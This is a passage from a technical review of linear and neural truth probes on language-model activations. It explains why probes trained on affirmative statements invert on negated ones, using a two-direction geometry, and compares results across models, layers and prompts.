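The inversion is nearly complete. For each probe trained on one kind of statement, the accuracies on affirmative and negated statements add up to little more than 100%, as they would if adding or removing "not" hardly ever changed the output. Linear probes showed the same inversion as neural network probes, which is further evidence against overfitting. The other two models, one of which was BERTNOT, gave similar results, so training a model to change its predictions after "not" was not enough to prevent the inversion.

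Singh and colleagues concluded that the models encode negation and factual truth separately and don't use one to update the other. The "truth" their probes detected stayed the same when the sentence was negated, so in this report's terms it was closer to association.

The last row of the table fits this account. To get the truth of a negated statement from two separate features, a probe has to reverse one of them whenever the other is present. A linear probe can't do this, so it can get at most three of the four kinds of sentence right, or 75%. A neural network can learn the reversal itself, so its 85% doesn't show that RoBERTa had already combined the two features.

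Levinstein and Herrmann's probe, trained on a mix of affirmative and negated statements, was a neural network, so it too could in principle have learned to combine the features. But its training data had only a few hundred negated statements, all on one topic, among more than 16,000 affirmative ones, whereas RoBERTa's probe had equal numbers of both on the same range of subjects. The poor accuracy of Levinstein and Herrmann's probe may be due as much to the shortage of negated examples as to anything missing from LLaMA 30B.

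The encoder results support the claim that training on affirmative statements leads a probe to "some other feature", but they also show that this can happen when a model handles "not" poorly. If the model never combines negation with the fact, an affirmative-trained probe can only find a feature that ignores negation. If the model does combine them, both kinds of feature are available and the probe has learned the wrong one. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies can't show which case applies to LLaMA 30B.

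Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers adds to the uncertainty. They read only the last part of the model because they expected it to process truth after wording and grammar. Readers of *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the short version of their paper posted online, objected that middle layers would have been better. One reported that the best probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was at layer 22 of 80. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-2-7B also did better at a middle layer, with an average accuracy of 83% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 32. If LLaMA 30B represents the truth of negated statements most clearly near its middle, Levinstein and Herrmann were reading the wrong activations.

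## Why does a probe's output reverse under negation?

A probe trained on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards if it relies more on a feature that ignores negation than on one that follows truth. In Bürger and colleagues' geometric account, a model's activations separate true statements from false ones along two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, all true statements lie on the same side. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the other. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses both directions because its training data don't distinguish them. On negated statements, the two directions' contributions to the probe's output have opposite signs.

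### The geometry of four sentences

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The account approximates the activation h as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic. Real activations scatter around these values, because each one also reflects the particular city, country or animal in the sentence.

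For affirmative statements p is +1, and the formula becomes μ + τ(t_G + t_P). For negated statements p is −1, and it becomes μ + τ(t_G − t_P). True and false statements therefore separate along a different direction in each case:

t_A = t_G + t_P for affirmative statements,

t_N = t_G − t_P for negated statements.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). The table lists each of the four Paris sentences with its position relative to μ and its scores from a probe along t_A and a probe along t_G.

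| Sentence | τ | τp | Position | Score along t_A | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |

The probe along t_A ranks the affirmative sentences correctly and the negated ones in reverse, while the probe along t_G ranks all four correctly. Training on affirmative sentences still favours t_A, because the true and false affirmative sentences are 3.6 units apart along t_A and only 2 units apart along t_G.

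### Inversion, chance or success

The general result takes one line of algebra. A probe along t_A gives a negated statement the score

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not t_G and t_P are at right angles. The same probe gives an affirmative statement the score τ|t_A|², which always has the right sign. Its results on negated statements depend on the balance between t_G and t_P, which can't be inferred from its results on affirmative ones.

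| Lengths of the two vectors | Angle between t_A and t_N | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| t_P longer than t_G | More than 90° | Inversion |
| Equal | 90° | Chance |
| t_P shorter than t_G | Less than 90° | Success |

If the two vectors are equally long, a probe along t_A scores at chance on negated statements, even though a probe along t_G would still separate true from false.

How far the AUROC moves from 0.5 also depends on the scatter. Suppose the scores of true negated statements average m, those of false ones average −m, and both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then

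AUROC = Φ(√2 · m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If m equals s, the AUROC is 0.92. If m equals −s, it is 0.08.

The geometry also bears on whether LLaMA 30B represented the truth of negated statements at all. If t_G were zero, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes would have been as wrong on negated facts as they were right on affirmative ones. The inversion was only partial, which is weak evidence that some t_G was present. It is weak because the probes weren't linear, and because extra scatter in the negated sentences would also have pulled accuracy towards 50%. RoBERTa's inversion was nearly complete, so it is closer to the case where t_G is zero.

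### Probes that don't point exactly along t_A

A trained probe rarely points exactly along t_A. For a linear probe with any direction w, the average scores are

τ (w · t_G + w · t_P) on affirmative statements,

τ (w · t_G − w · t_P) on negated statements.

The probe works on the affirmative statements and inverts on the negated ones if w · t_P is larger than the absolute value of w · t_G.

The training method affects w. Taking the difference between the two mean activations gives a multiple of t_A. Logistic regression, the most common method, also takes the scatter into account. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed data with the same scatter in both classes, it finds the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This gives more weight to directions in which the activations scatter little. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, with independent scatter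 of standard deviation s_G along one and s_P along the other, the score of a negated statement becomes

τ (|t_G|²/s_G² − |t_P|²/s_P²).

Whether the probe inverts then depends on the length of each vector relative to the scatter along it. A logistic probe can invert even if t_P is the shorter vector, provided the feature t_P represents is much less noisy than truth. Different kinds of probe trained on the same activations could therefore differ in whether they invert.

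Ying and colleagues found that this kind of geometry predicts how well a probe trained in one domain works in another. They compared probes using the Mahalanobis cosine, a version of the cosine that adjusts for how widely the activations vary in each direction. It accounted for 98% of the variation in cross-domain performance. Their domains were different types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional, but the same reasoning applies to affirmative and negated statements.

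### Evidence that the plane is shared

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: LLaMA3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They read the activation at the last token, as the slides for their talk illustrate. They used statements on their six topics in both affirmative and negated form. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) reused these data in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* and counted 5,202 statements.

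Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They chose it using a ratio that is large when the average activations of true and false statements are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

Least squares then yields the two vectors, by finding the values of μ, t_G and t_P that bring the formula closest to the measured activations. Each topic has its own μ, so a difference in subject matter doesn't count as a difference in truth. Write AT for the average activation of the affirmative true statements, AF for the affirmative false ones, and NT and NF for their negated counterparts. If the four groups are the same size, the solution is

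t_G = (AT − AF + NT − NF) / 4,

t_P = (AT − AF − NT + NF) / 4.

Bürger and colleagues plotted the activations in the plane containing t_G and t_P. In all four models, true and false affirmative statements separated along one line, and true and false negated statements separated along another.

One plane captures much of the difference between true and false across all six topics. This would be weaker evidence with a single topic, which has only two truth-related difference vectors, AT − AF and NT − NF, because any two vectors lie in a plane. The six topics give twelve vectors, which could have pointed in twelve unrelated directions. Directions fitted on some of the topics also worked on topics left out of the fit, which would be unlikely if each topic had its own plane.

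A probe trained on only a few thousand statements may overfit. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, who trained linear probes on the same data, repeated some of their experiments using only the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most. The probes generalised slightly better, so the truth-related differences evidently don't depend on thousands of small details.

The second dimension does not show up in affirmative data. Vicidomini looked for it in affirmative pairs made by swapping a content word. Adding a second direction to the best single one changed the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.931 on well-known facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact. The formula predicts this, because t_G and t_P always occur in the same combination in affirmative statements and so act as one vector. A researcher with only affirmative data could reasonably conclude that truth has a single direction in the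 model.

### How much lies outside the plane?

The two directions don't explain all of the truth-related variance. Poulis and colleagues measured how much each one explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of one of the original models. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33 of it, which leaves roughly a third unexplained if the shares can be added. The balance between the directions changes greatly from layer to layer, and Poulis and colleagues regard the near-equality at layer 12 as a stage of the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions.

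Some of the remainder probably comes from differences between kinds of fact. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.638, while a full linear probe reached 0.841. That is a gap of 0.203, compared with 0.062 on CounterFact alone. The direction that best separates true from false probably varies with the subject matter, so no single direction is best for all of the statements. Polarity can't explain the larger gap, because all of the statements were affirmative.

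Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, also argue that a single direction may be too simple an account. They looked for cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding several basic directions in non-negative amounts. Shifting activations along directions in these cones reliably flipped models' responses to factual statements, so a model may have more than two directions that affect what it treats as true. This is compatible with the explanation of inversion, which requires only that some of what the probe reads changes sign relative to truth when the statement is negated.

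### A worked example in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Vicidomini's polarity analysis of Qwen2.5-1.5B gives enough numbers to check the account. Vicidomini used facts written in all four forms and computed t_A and t_N from the group averages. The angle between them was about 115° (cosine −0.415). The AUROCs below are for facts held out of the fit, at layer 14, which Vicidomini chose for its performance on affirmative statements.

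| Direction | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | Affirmative | 0.981 |
| t_A | Negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | Negated | 0.954 |

The activations at this layer distinguish true negated statements from false ones, since t_G separates them well. But the direction learned from affirmative statements classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true.

The cosine also shows how much longer t_P is than t_G. If the two are at right angles, t_A and t_N have the same length, and

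cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

Setting this to −0.415 and solving gives

|t_P|² / |t_G|² = (1 + 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) ≈ 2.4.

So t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The estimate doesn't depend much on the right angle. Even if t_A were twice or half as long as t_N, the squared length of t_P would still be about 2.0 times that of t_G.

The inversion is stronger than these lengths alone would predict. If scores are normally distributed with the same scatter for affirmative and negated statements, an AUROC of 0.981 on the affirmative ones and a cosine of −0.415 imply an AUROC of about 0.19 on the negated ones, but the measured value was 0.079. If the scatter is also the same in every direction, t_G should score about 0.87 on the negated statements, but it scored 0.954. Both differences would make sense if the negated statements scattered less around their averages than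 the affirmative ones did. The two-direction formula correctly predicts the direction and rough size of the effect, but the scatter has to be measured separately.

In a further test, Vicidomini found t_P without using labels for truth or polarity. The method was to pool affirmative pairs with negated pairs, each consisting of a true and a false sentence, and subtract one activation from the other within each pair. Singular value decomposition then gave the direction in which these differences were largest. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

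The formula explains why. The differences are multiples of t_A in the affirmative pairs and of t_N in the negated ones. For a direction u of length 1, with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the sum of the squared differences along u is proportional to

(u · t_A)² + (u · t_N)² = 2(u · t_G)² + 2(u · t_P)².

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this expression is largest when u points along the longer of the two. The method finds t_P in this model because t_P is longer than t_G. In a model or layer where t_G was longer, it would find t_G. The order of the sentences in a pair doesn't matter, since the expression contains only squares.

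### Opposed, orthogonal and aligned axes

Marks and Tegmark had described much of this pattern in 2023 from plots of activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and plotted each statement along the top two. The method doesn't use truth labels, so if true and false statements separate in the plots, the difference between them must be one of the largest in the data. A trained probe can detect much smaller differences.

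In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated clearly within most of the simple datasets, but not always in the same direction. In early layers, the directions for cities and neg_cities were opposite. They were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. These match the three cases in the table of lengths above, with t_P longer than t_G in early layers, about equal at layer 12, and shorter in later layers.

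Their explanation uses two features. One, f+, correlates with truth in both datasets. The other, f−, correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For cities and neg_cities, they suggest that f+ might be truth and f− might be "close association". The plots depend on how salient each feature is, meaning how much the activations vary along its direction. If only f+ is salient, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If only f− is salient, they separate in opposite directions. If both are salient, the two lines of separation lie at an angle to each other.

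Bürger and colleagues' t_G and t_P play the same roles as f+ and f−. Their formula is more exact because it specifies how the two features combine and lets researchers estimate both from labelled data. Marks and Tegmark's version is less exact but applies more widely, since it covers any two datasets between which a feature's correlation with truth changes sign.

True and false statements also separated in opposite directions without negation in LLaMA-2-13B, when the model was given their datasets of "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements. The natural candidate for f− is whether the first number is larger, which makes a statement true in one dataset and false in the other. In LLaMA-2-70B, both datasets separated in the same direction. LLaMA-2-7B showed neither pattern, and its activations clustered by surface features such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

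### What t_P represents

The name "polarity-sensitive truth direction" is easy to misunderstand, and some papers describe t_P as if it marked whether a sentence is negated. Poulis and colleagues write that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity". Vicidomini gives the correct formula for t_P but says that Bürger and colleagues constructed it by separating affirmative from negated statements.

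A direction that did that would be a different vector, the average for affirmative statements minus the average for negated ones:

d = (AT + AF − NT − NF) / 2.

A polarity direction can't explain the inversion, though models may well have one, since a probe can easily detect the word "not". All affirmative statements have the same polarity, so a probe that read only polarity would give them all the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. But the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements.

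| Direction | Groups on the positive side | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | True statements of both kinds | 1 | 1 |
| t_P | Affirmative true and negated false | 1 | 0 |
| d | All affirmative statements | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table assumes that the directions are at right angles and that there is no scatter. The positive side of t_P contains affirmative true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and negated false ones, such as "Paris is not in France". Both name places that belong together, so in simple factual data like this, truth multiplied by polarity is the same as association.

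Vicidomini's pairs also rule out d. Both sentences in a pair have the same polarity, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels anything that marks the presence of "not". The direction the method found must therefore distinguish true from false within each kind of statement.

t_P represents an XOR, since τp is +1 when exactly one of "the statement is true" and "the statement is negated" holds. The model more plausibly computes τp first and combines it with polarity to get the statement's truth, rather than starting from truth. It can recognise that Paris and France belong together without taking "not" into account, but to represent the truth of a negated statement it has to combine that association with the negation. Models may also represent XORs that have no such simple interpretation, which would make confounds harder to anticipate.

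Neither the averages nor an inverted score can prove that t_P represents association in particular. The fit also doesn't guarantee that t_G is a single feature. t_G could be a sum of several features that all happen to match the truth values of short English sentences on six topics.

Confusing t_P with d can lead to the wrong remedy. Someone who thinks the probe has picked up the word "not" might subtract the average activation of the negated statements before scoring them. That removes d but leaves the inversion unchanged, because t_P contributes with opposite signs to true and false negated statements and so cancels out of the average when there are equal numbers of each.

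## Is the failure in the probe, the model or the layer?

A probe that gives inverted results on negated statements may be reading the wrong direction in a model that does represent their truth. Or the model may never combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, or may do so only in layers after the one the probe reads. Each explanation fits some of the evidence. The kind of classifier makes little difference. Model and layer both matter, and their effects can't be separated by reading only one layer per model.

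### Nine models and four kinds of probe

Bao and colleagues place the fault mainly in the language model. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, the difference between the mean activations, a small neural network, and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. They ran this test on eight Llama models and on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model about the size of the smallest of these.

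| Model | Layer read | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 of 32 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12 and 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 of 6 |

If the topics were independent, a probe that scored at random would exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on three of the six on average, and on four or more about a third of the time. The four successes in the middle rows are therefore weak evidence that those models represent truth in the same way for both kinds of statement, and one of Mistral-7B's four was marginal. The top and bottom rows are more informative, because six failures or six successes would each happen by chance only once in 64 tests. The probes for Llama-2-7B were probably inverting,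 and those for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were probably tracking something that keeps its relation to truth when "not" is added.

Bao and colleagues infer that t_A moves closer to t_G as models become more capable. The four kinds of probe agreed closely from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which rules out the choice of classifier as the cause of the failure. The training data could still be the cause, since all four learned from affirmative statements alone and could rely on association equally well.

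In Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_G still separated the negated statements well at the layer where t_A inverted. This model would have failed Bao and colleagues' test, even though its activations contain a direction that works for negated statements.

Better transfer in stronger models is not limited to negation. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better across their datasets in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Those models belong to one generation, so they differ in size but share much else. Size isn't decisive, though, because Mistral-7B did as well in Bao and colleagues' count as Llama-2-13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

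### One model at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, while those in the middle layers did well. The language model, the facts and the training method were the same for every probe, so the difference must come from the layer.

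The balance between t_P and t_G explains the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, and the vectors are at right angles, then

cos(t_A, t_N) = (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58.

This corresponds to an angle of about 126° between the directions for affirmative and negated statements, well into the range where a probe inverts. At layer 12, the shares of t_G and t_P were about equal and the angle was about 90°, so a probe along t_A should score near chance. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was falling. The predicted crossing point therefore lies between the last inverted layer and the layers where transfer succeeds.

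The directions of the probes support Poulis and colleagues' view that the two-direction picture at layer 12 is a transitional stage. Probes from different early layers point in different directions, the directions change sharply in the middle layers, and probes from later layers resemble one another. Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B show a similar sequence in an older model.

A probe's accuracy on affirmative statements does not show which layer to use. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy on these statements would pick layer 4, where the probe gets almost every negated comparison backwards.

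### Separating the model from the layer

Bao and colleagues read one layer per model, and for several models that layer was close to the crossing point. They read both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B at layer 13. At layer 12, Poulis and colleagues found the two shares about equal in the first model, and Marks and Tegmark found the directions roughly perpendicular in the second. Near the crossing point, small differences between topics can move an AUROC above or below 0.5. The four successes out of six may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than how well these models handle negation.

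Bao and colleagues chose these layers using the same variance ratio as Bürger and colleagues, calculated over a mixture of affirmative, negated and compound statements. When there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the averages for true and false, so using this mixture favours layers where t_G is large compared with the scatter. t_G may still be shorter than t_P in those layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks.

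Small models can pass the test in later layers. Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments on three other instruction-tuned models, and transfer between affirmative and negated statements about cities was consistently strong in the later layers of all three. The smallest, Gemma-2-2b-it, has 2.1 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama-2-7B, which failed on every topic at layers 12 and 13.

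But the choice of layer can't explain every failure. In Llama-2-7B, the variance ratio had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations. For the other five topics, true and false statements were barely separated at any layer once affirmative and negated statements were mixed, which suggests a weakness in the model. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layer 14, t_P was still longer than t_G, whereas at the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G was longer. The shift from t_P to t_G happens at different depths in different models, and in some it may never finish.

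### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most truth probes read the activations for a bare statement, which gives the model no particular reason to work out whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

For affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities, the directions the probes found with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in certain layers when the instruction was added to the same statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave very similar directions.

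Control prompts narrowed down the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. With the question but without "Answer", the directions were close to those for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to change them. Putting a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less, and transfer between tasks stayed about the same as with no instruction.

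The instruction also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on bare one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities. With any of the instructions, the average rose to 1.0. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred weakly without an instruction but reached an average of 0.96 with one.

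This is better evidence of a shared truth direction than transfer from one set of city statements to another, because equations contain no information about which cities are in which countries. The AUROC averaged 0.96 over three kinds of statement, so it must have been at least 0.88 on the negated ones, which means these probes weren't inverting.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. A probe applied after "Answer:" may be detecting the reply the model is about to give. If it detected only that, it would be of little use for catching a model that intends to lie. The comparison of transfer under different prompts also covers only layers from about 60% of the model's depth onwards, so it doesn't show whether an instruction would prevent the inversion in early layers.

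### Truth in the activations, errors in the answers

Truth probes can also succeed where a model's own answers fail, as they did for two base models in *Represented but misread*. The experiments used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The prompt asked whether the statement was true or false, and the answer's score was the log probability of "True" minus that of "False". The probes read the last token of the same prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers.

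The table gives results for OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model to imitate example conversations. The AUROCs are converted from the paper's sensitivity measure, d′, using the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

| Score on negated statements | OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 fine-tuned | Apertus base | Apertus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
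| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

On the paper's interpretation, the base models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result in their answers, and fine-tuning repaired this. Fine-tuning clearly repaired the answers, but it is less clear that the base models had combined the fact with the negation.

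The probes in the first row were trained only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the things they name are not associated. A probe could score 1.00 by detecting that Bokaro and China don't belong together and calling the statement true, without using "not". A representation of association alone would also produce the scores in the second row, which are well below chance for both base models. Showing that a model has combined fact and negation requires a single linear direction that separates true from false among affirmative and negated statements together. As with LLaMA 30B, the incomplete inversion is only weak evidence of a t_G.

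One set of further experiments looked for where the repair takes place by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. In both models, this placed the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16 of 32. These are close to the layers where t_G overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the step that combines the negation with the fact.

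A second method copies activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at chosen token positions. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, although the later layers were still the base model's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the better representation. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while copying those for the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

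So "misread" describes Apertus better than it describes OLMo 2. The difference also matters for the choice of token to probe, because a probe at the statement's full stop would miss a correction that the model makes only at later tokens, when it prepares its answer.

The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B did not have this problem. They already ordered the negated statements perfectly in their answers, so fine-tuning could not improve the ordering.

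The layer also doesn't fully explain inversion in these results. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus still showed inversion two thirds of the way through the network, well past the point where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had recovered. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so part of the recovery they found may depend on post-training. But post-training did not change the success counts in three of the four pairs of Llama models that Bao and colleagues tested, so its effect probably varies between model families.

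### How models compute negation

To represent the truth of a negated statement, a model has to combine information about "not" with the claim it applies to. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not".

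Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, copy the information from earlier tokens to later ones. By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activation at the end of the negated phrase ("amphibian") was enough for a linear classifier to detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. Around layer 14, attention heads carry information about the whole phrase "not an amphibian" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Disabling the heads in those layers sharply reduced the model's accuracy on negated sentences.

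Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might use this information. It could suppress words related to the negated concept, or it could construct a representation of what remains, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid". To find out which happens, they converted the attention heads' output into scores for each word in the vocabulary. The heads promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia".

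In more than 80% of cases, the ten most strongly promoted words in at least one middle layer included one that another language model judged related to the negated phrase. Words related to the original concept were among the most suppressed in only a little over 30% of cases. Construction and suppression therefore both occur, and construction seems more important. These percentages depend on a lenient criterion, since one related word in any of nine layers was enough.

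The timing fits the results from truth probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the negated phrase by layer 4, but the model doesn't pass on a combined meaning until around layer 14. In the instruction-tuned version, truth probes invert from layer 4 to layer 10 and recover in the middle layers. So in the early layers, a model can contain both the association and the negation without having combined them. The match is only approximate, because finishing a sentence and representing the truth of a complete one are different tasks.

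The constructed representation doesn't always determine the answer. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred the correct word on only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of the affirmative ones. Yet adding "not" moved the model's preference towards the correct word in 95% to 98% of pairs. The errors came mainly from attention heads in the middle-to-late layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, though these figures are slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues report the best layer for each model.

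Models also have a direction for the presence of negation, separate from truth. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed this direction by subtracting the average activation of affirmative sentences from that of their negated versions, then added it to a model's activations while the model translated. In most combinations of six models and four languages, adding the direction inserted a negation into at least 80% of affirmative sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from at least 80% of negated ones. Random directions typically had no effect. A direction computed from English sentences also worked for French, Vietnamese and Chinese, though in some cases it added a negation to only about half of the sentences.

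This is the polarity direction d, not t_P. Nguyen and colleagues' results show that models use d, but not that they combine it with the facts to work out what is true.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested that combination directly. They gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Write m = 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and m = 0 otherwise, and write each polarity as +1 for affirmative or −1 for negated. Their hypothesis is that the model computes

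r = m × (polarity of the assumption) × (polarity of the claim),

and answers "true" for +1, "false" for −1 and "cannot be determined" for 0. This closely resembles truth = polarity × association, with the given assumption in place of the model's knowledge of the world.

For each variable, Doan and colleagues looked for a small set of directions that appeared to carry it. They then replaced that part of the activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. For the polarity of the claim, the answer changed as predicted in 88.1% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini, even on whichever control gave the worst result. For the polarity of the assumption, the figures were 70.2% and 68.3%. These results support the idea that the models represent polarity separately and combine it with the match between events. The formula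 describes this combination only approximately, however, since the directions for relative polarity transferred only partly between matching and non-matching events.

Negation is hard to localise to particular components, so the layer numbers above may not carry over to other sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* identifies a small group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, including one in layer 5. Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences but more sensitive on another dataset, xNot360. Heads that seem to process negation in one dataset may therefore do something narrower.

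### Checking the model's own answers

Any negation test of a probe should include a behavioural check, in which the researcher asks the model whether the same affirmative and negated statements are true. Without one, a researcher who sees a probe invert can't tell whether the model handles these negations at all. Poulis and colleagues, for example, leave this check to later work. Doan and colleagues first ran behavioural tests on seven models, then examined the activations of two of the three that scored above 85% on every test.

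A model's answers can hide what it can distinguish, so this check needs care. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus almost always answered "False", so each would have got about half of the negated statements right. But the probabilities of "True" and "False" ranked the statements mostly correctly for OLMo 2 and mostly in reverse for Apertus. Researchers should therefore report an AUROC based on these probabilities as well as accuracy. They should also check that the two words together have a substantial share of the probability. In the Gemma 3 base models that share was only 18% to 32%, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

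The wording of the prompt also affects the model's answers. When the statement came before the question instead of after it, the AUROC of the answers fell from 0.71 to 0.46 for the OLMo 2 base model and from 0.27 to 0.07 for Apertus. The order in which the prompt offers "True" and "False" can affect the answer too, so the experiments averaged over both orders. One prompt is therefore not enough to establish that a model can't judge negated statements.

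With the model's answers in hand, a probe's result on negated statements is easier to interpret.

| Model's answers | Affirmative-trained probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The probe reads something that follows truth through negation |
| Right | Inverted | The model handles the negation, but the probe has the wrong direction, layer or token |
| Wrong | Right | The model represents the truth, but later processing spoils the answer |
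| Wrong | Inverted | Undecided: the model may not combine "not" with the fact, or both the probe and the answers may miss it |

In the last case, training a new probe at every layer on all four kinds of statement can help to locate the failure. If a linear probe separates true from false among affirmative and negated statements together, the model has combined the negation with the fact.

The probe and the behavioural check should also use the same prompt. Correct answers show that a model can work out the truth of a negated statement when asked, but it may not do so when it only reads the statement. Even with the same prompt, the two results can differ considerably. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2's answers to the negated statements had an AUROC of 0.99, but the probe trained on affirmative statements reached only 0.69 when applied to the final token of the same prompt.

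## What do conjunction, disjunction and entailment add?

A model that handles "not" may still mishandle "and" or "or", so several researchers have extended the negation test to statements with more than one part. These statements are harder for the model, but they do not necessarily expose a confound better, because a probe that detects only which names belong together can rank conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements perfectly.

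### Balancing the labels

Marks and Tegmark built their compound datasets by joining pairs of statements from their cities dataset. The conjunctions have the form "It is the case both that A and that B", and the disjunctions "It is the case either that A or that B". There are 1,500 of each.

A conjunction is true only if both its parts are true. If each part were true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, and a probe that called every one of them false would be 75% accurate. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each part of a conjunction true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that

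P(both parts true) = 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2.

Each part of a disjunction was true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, so half of the disjunctions had two false parts and were therefore false.

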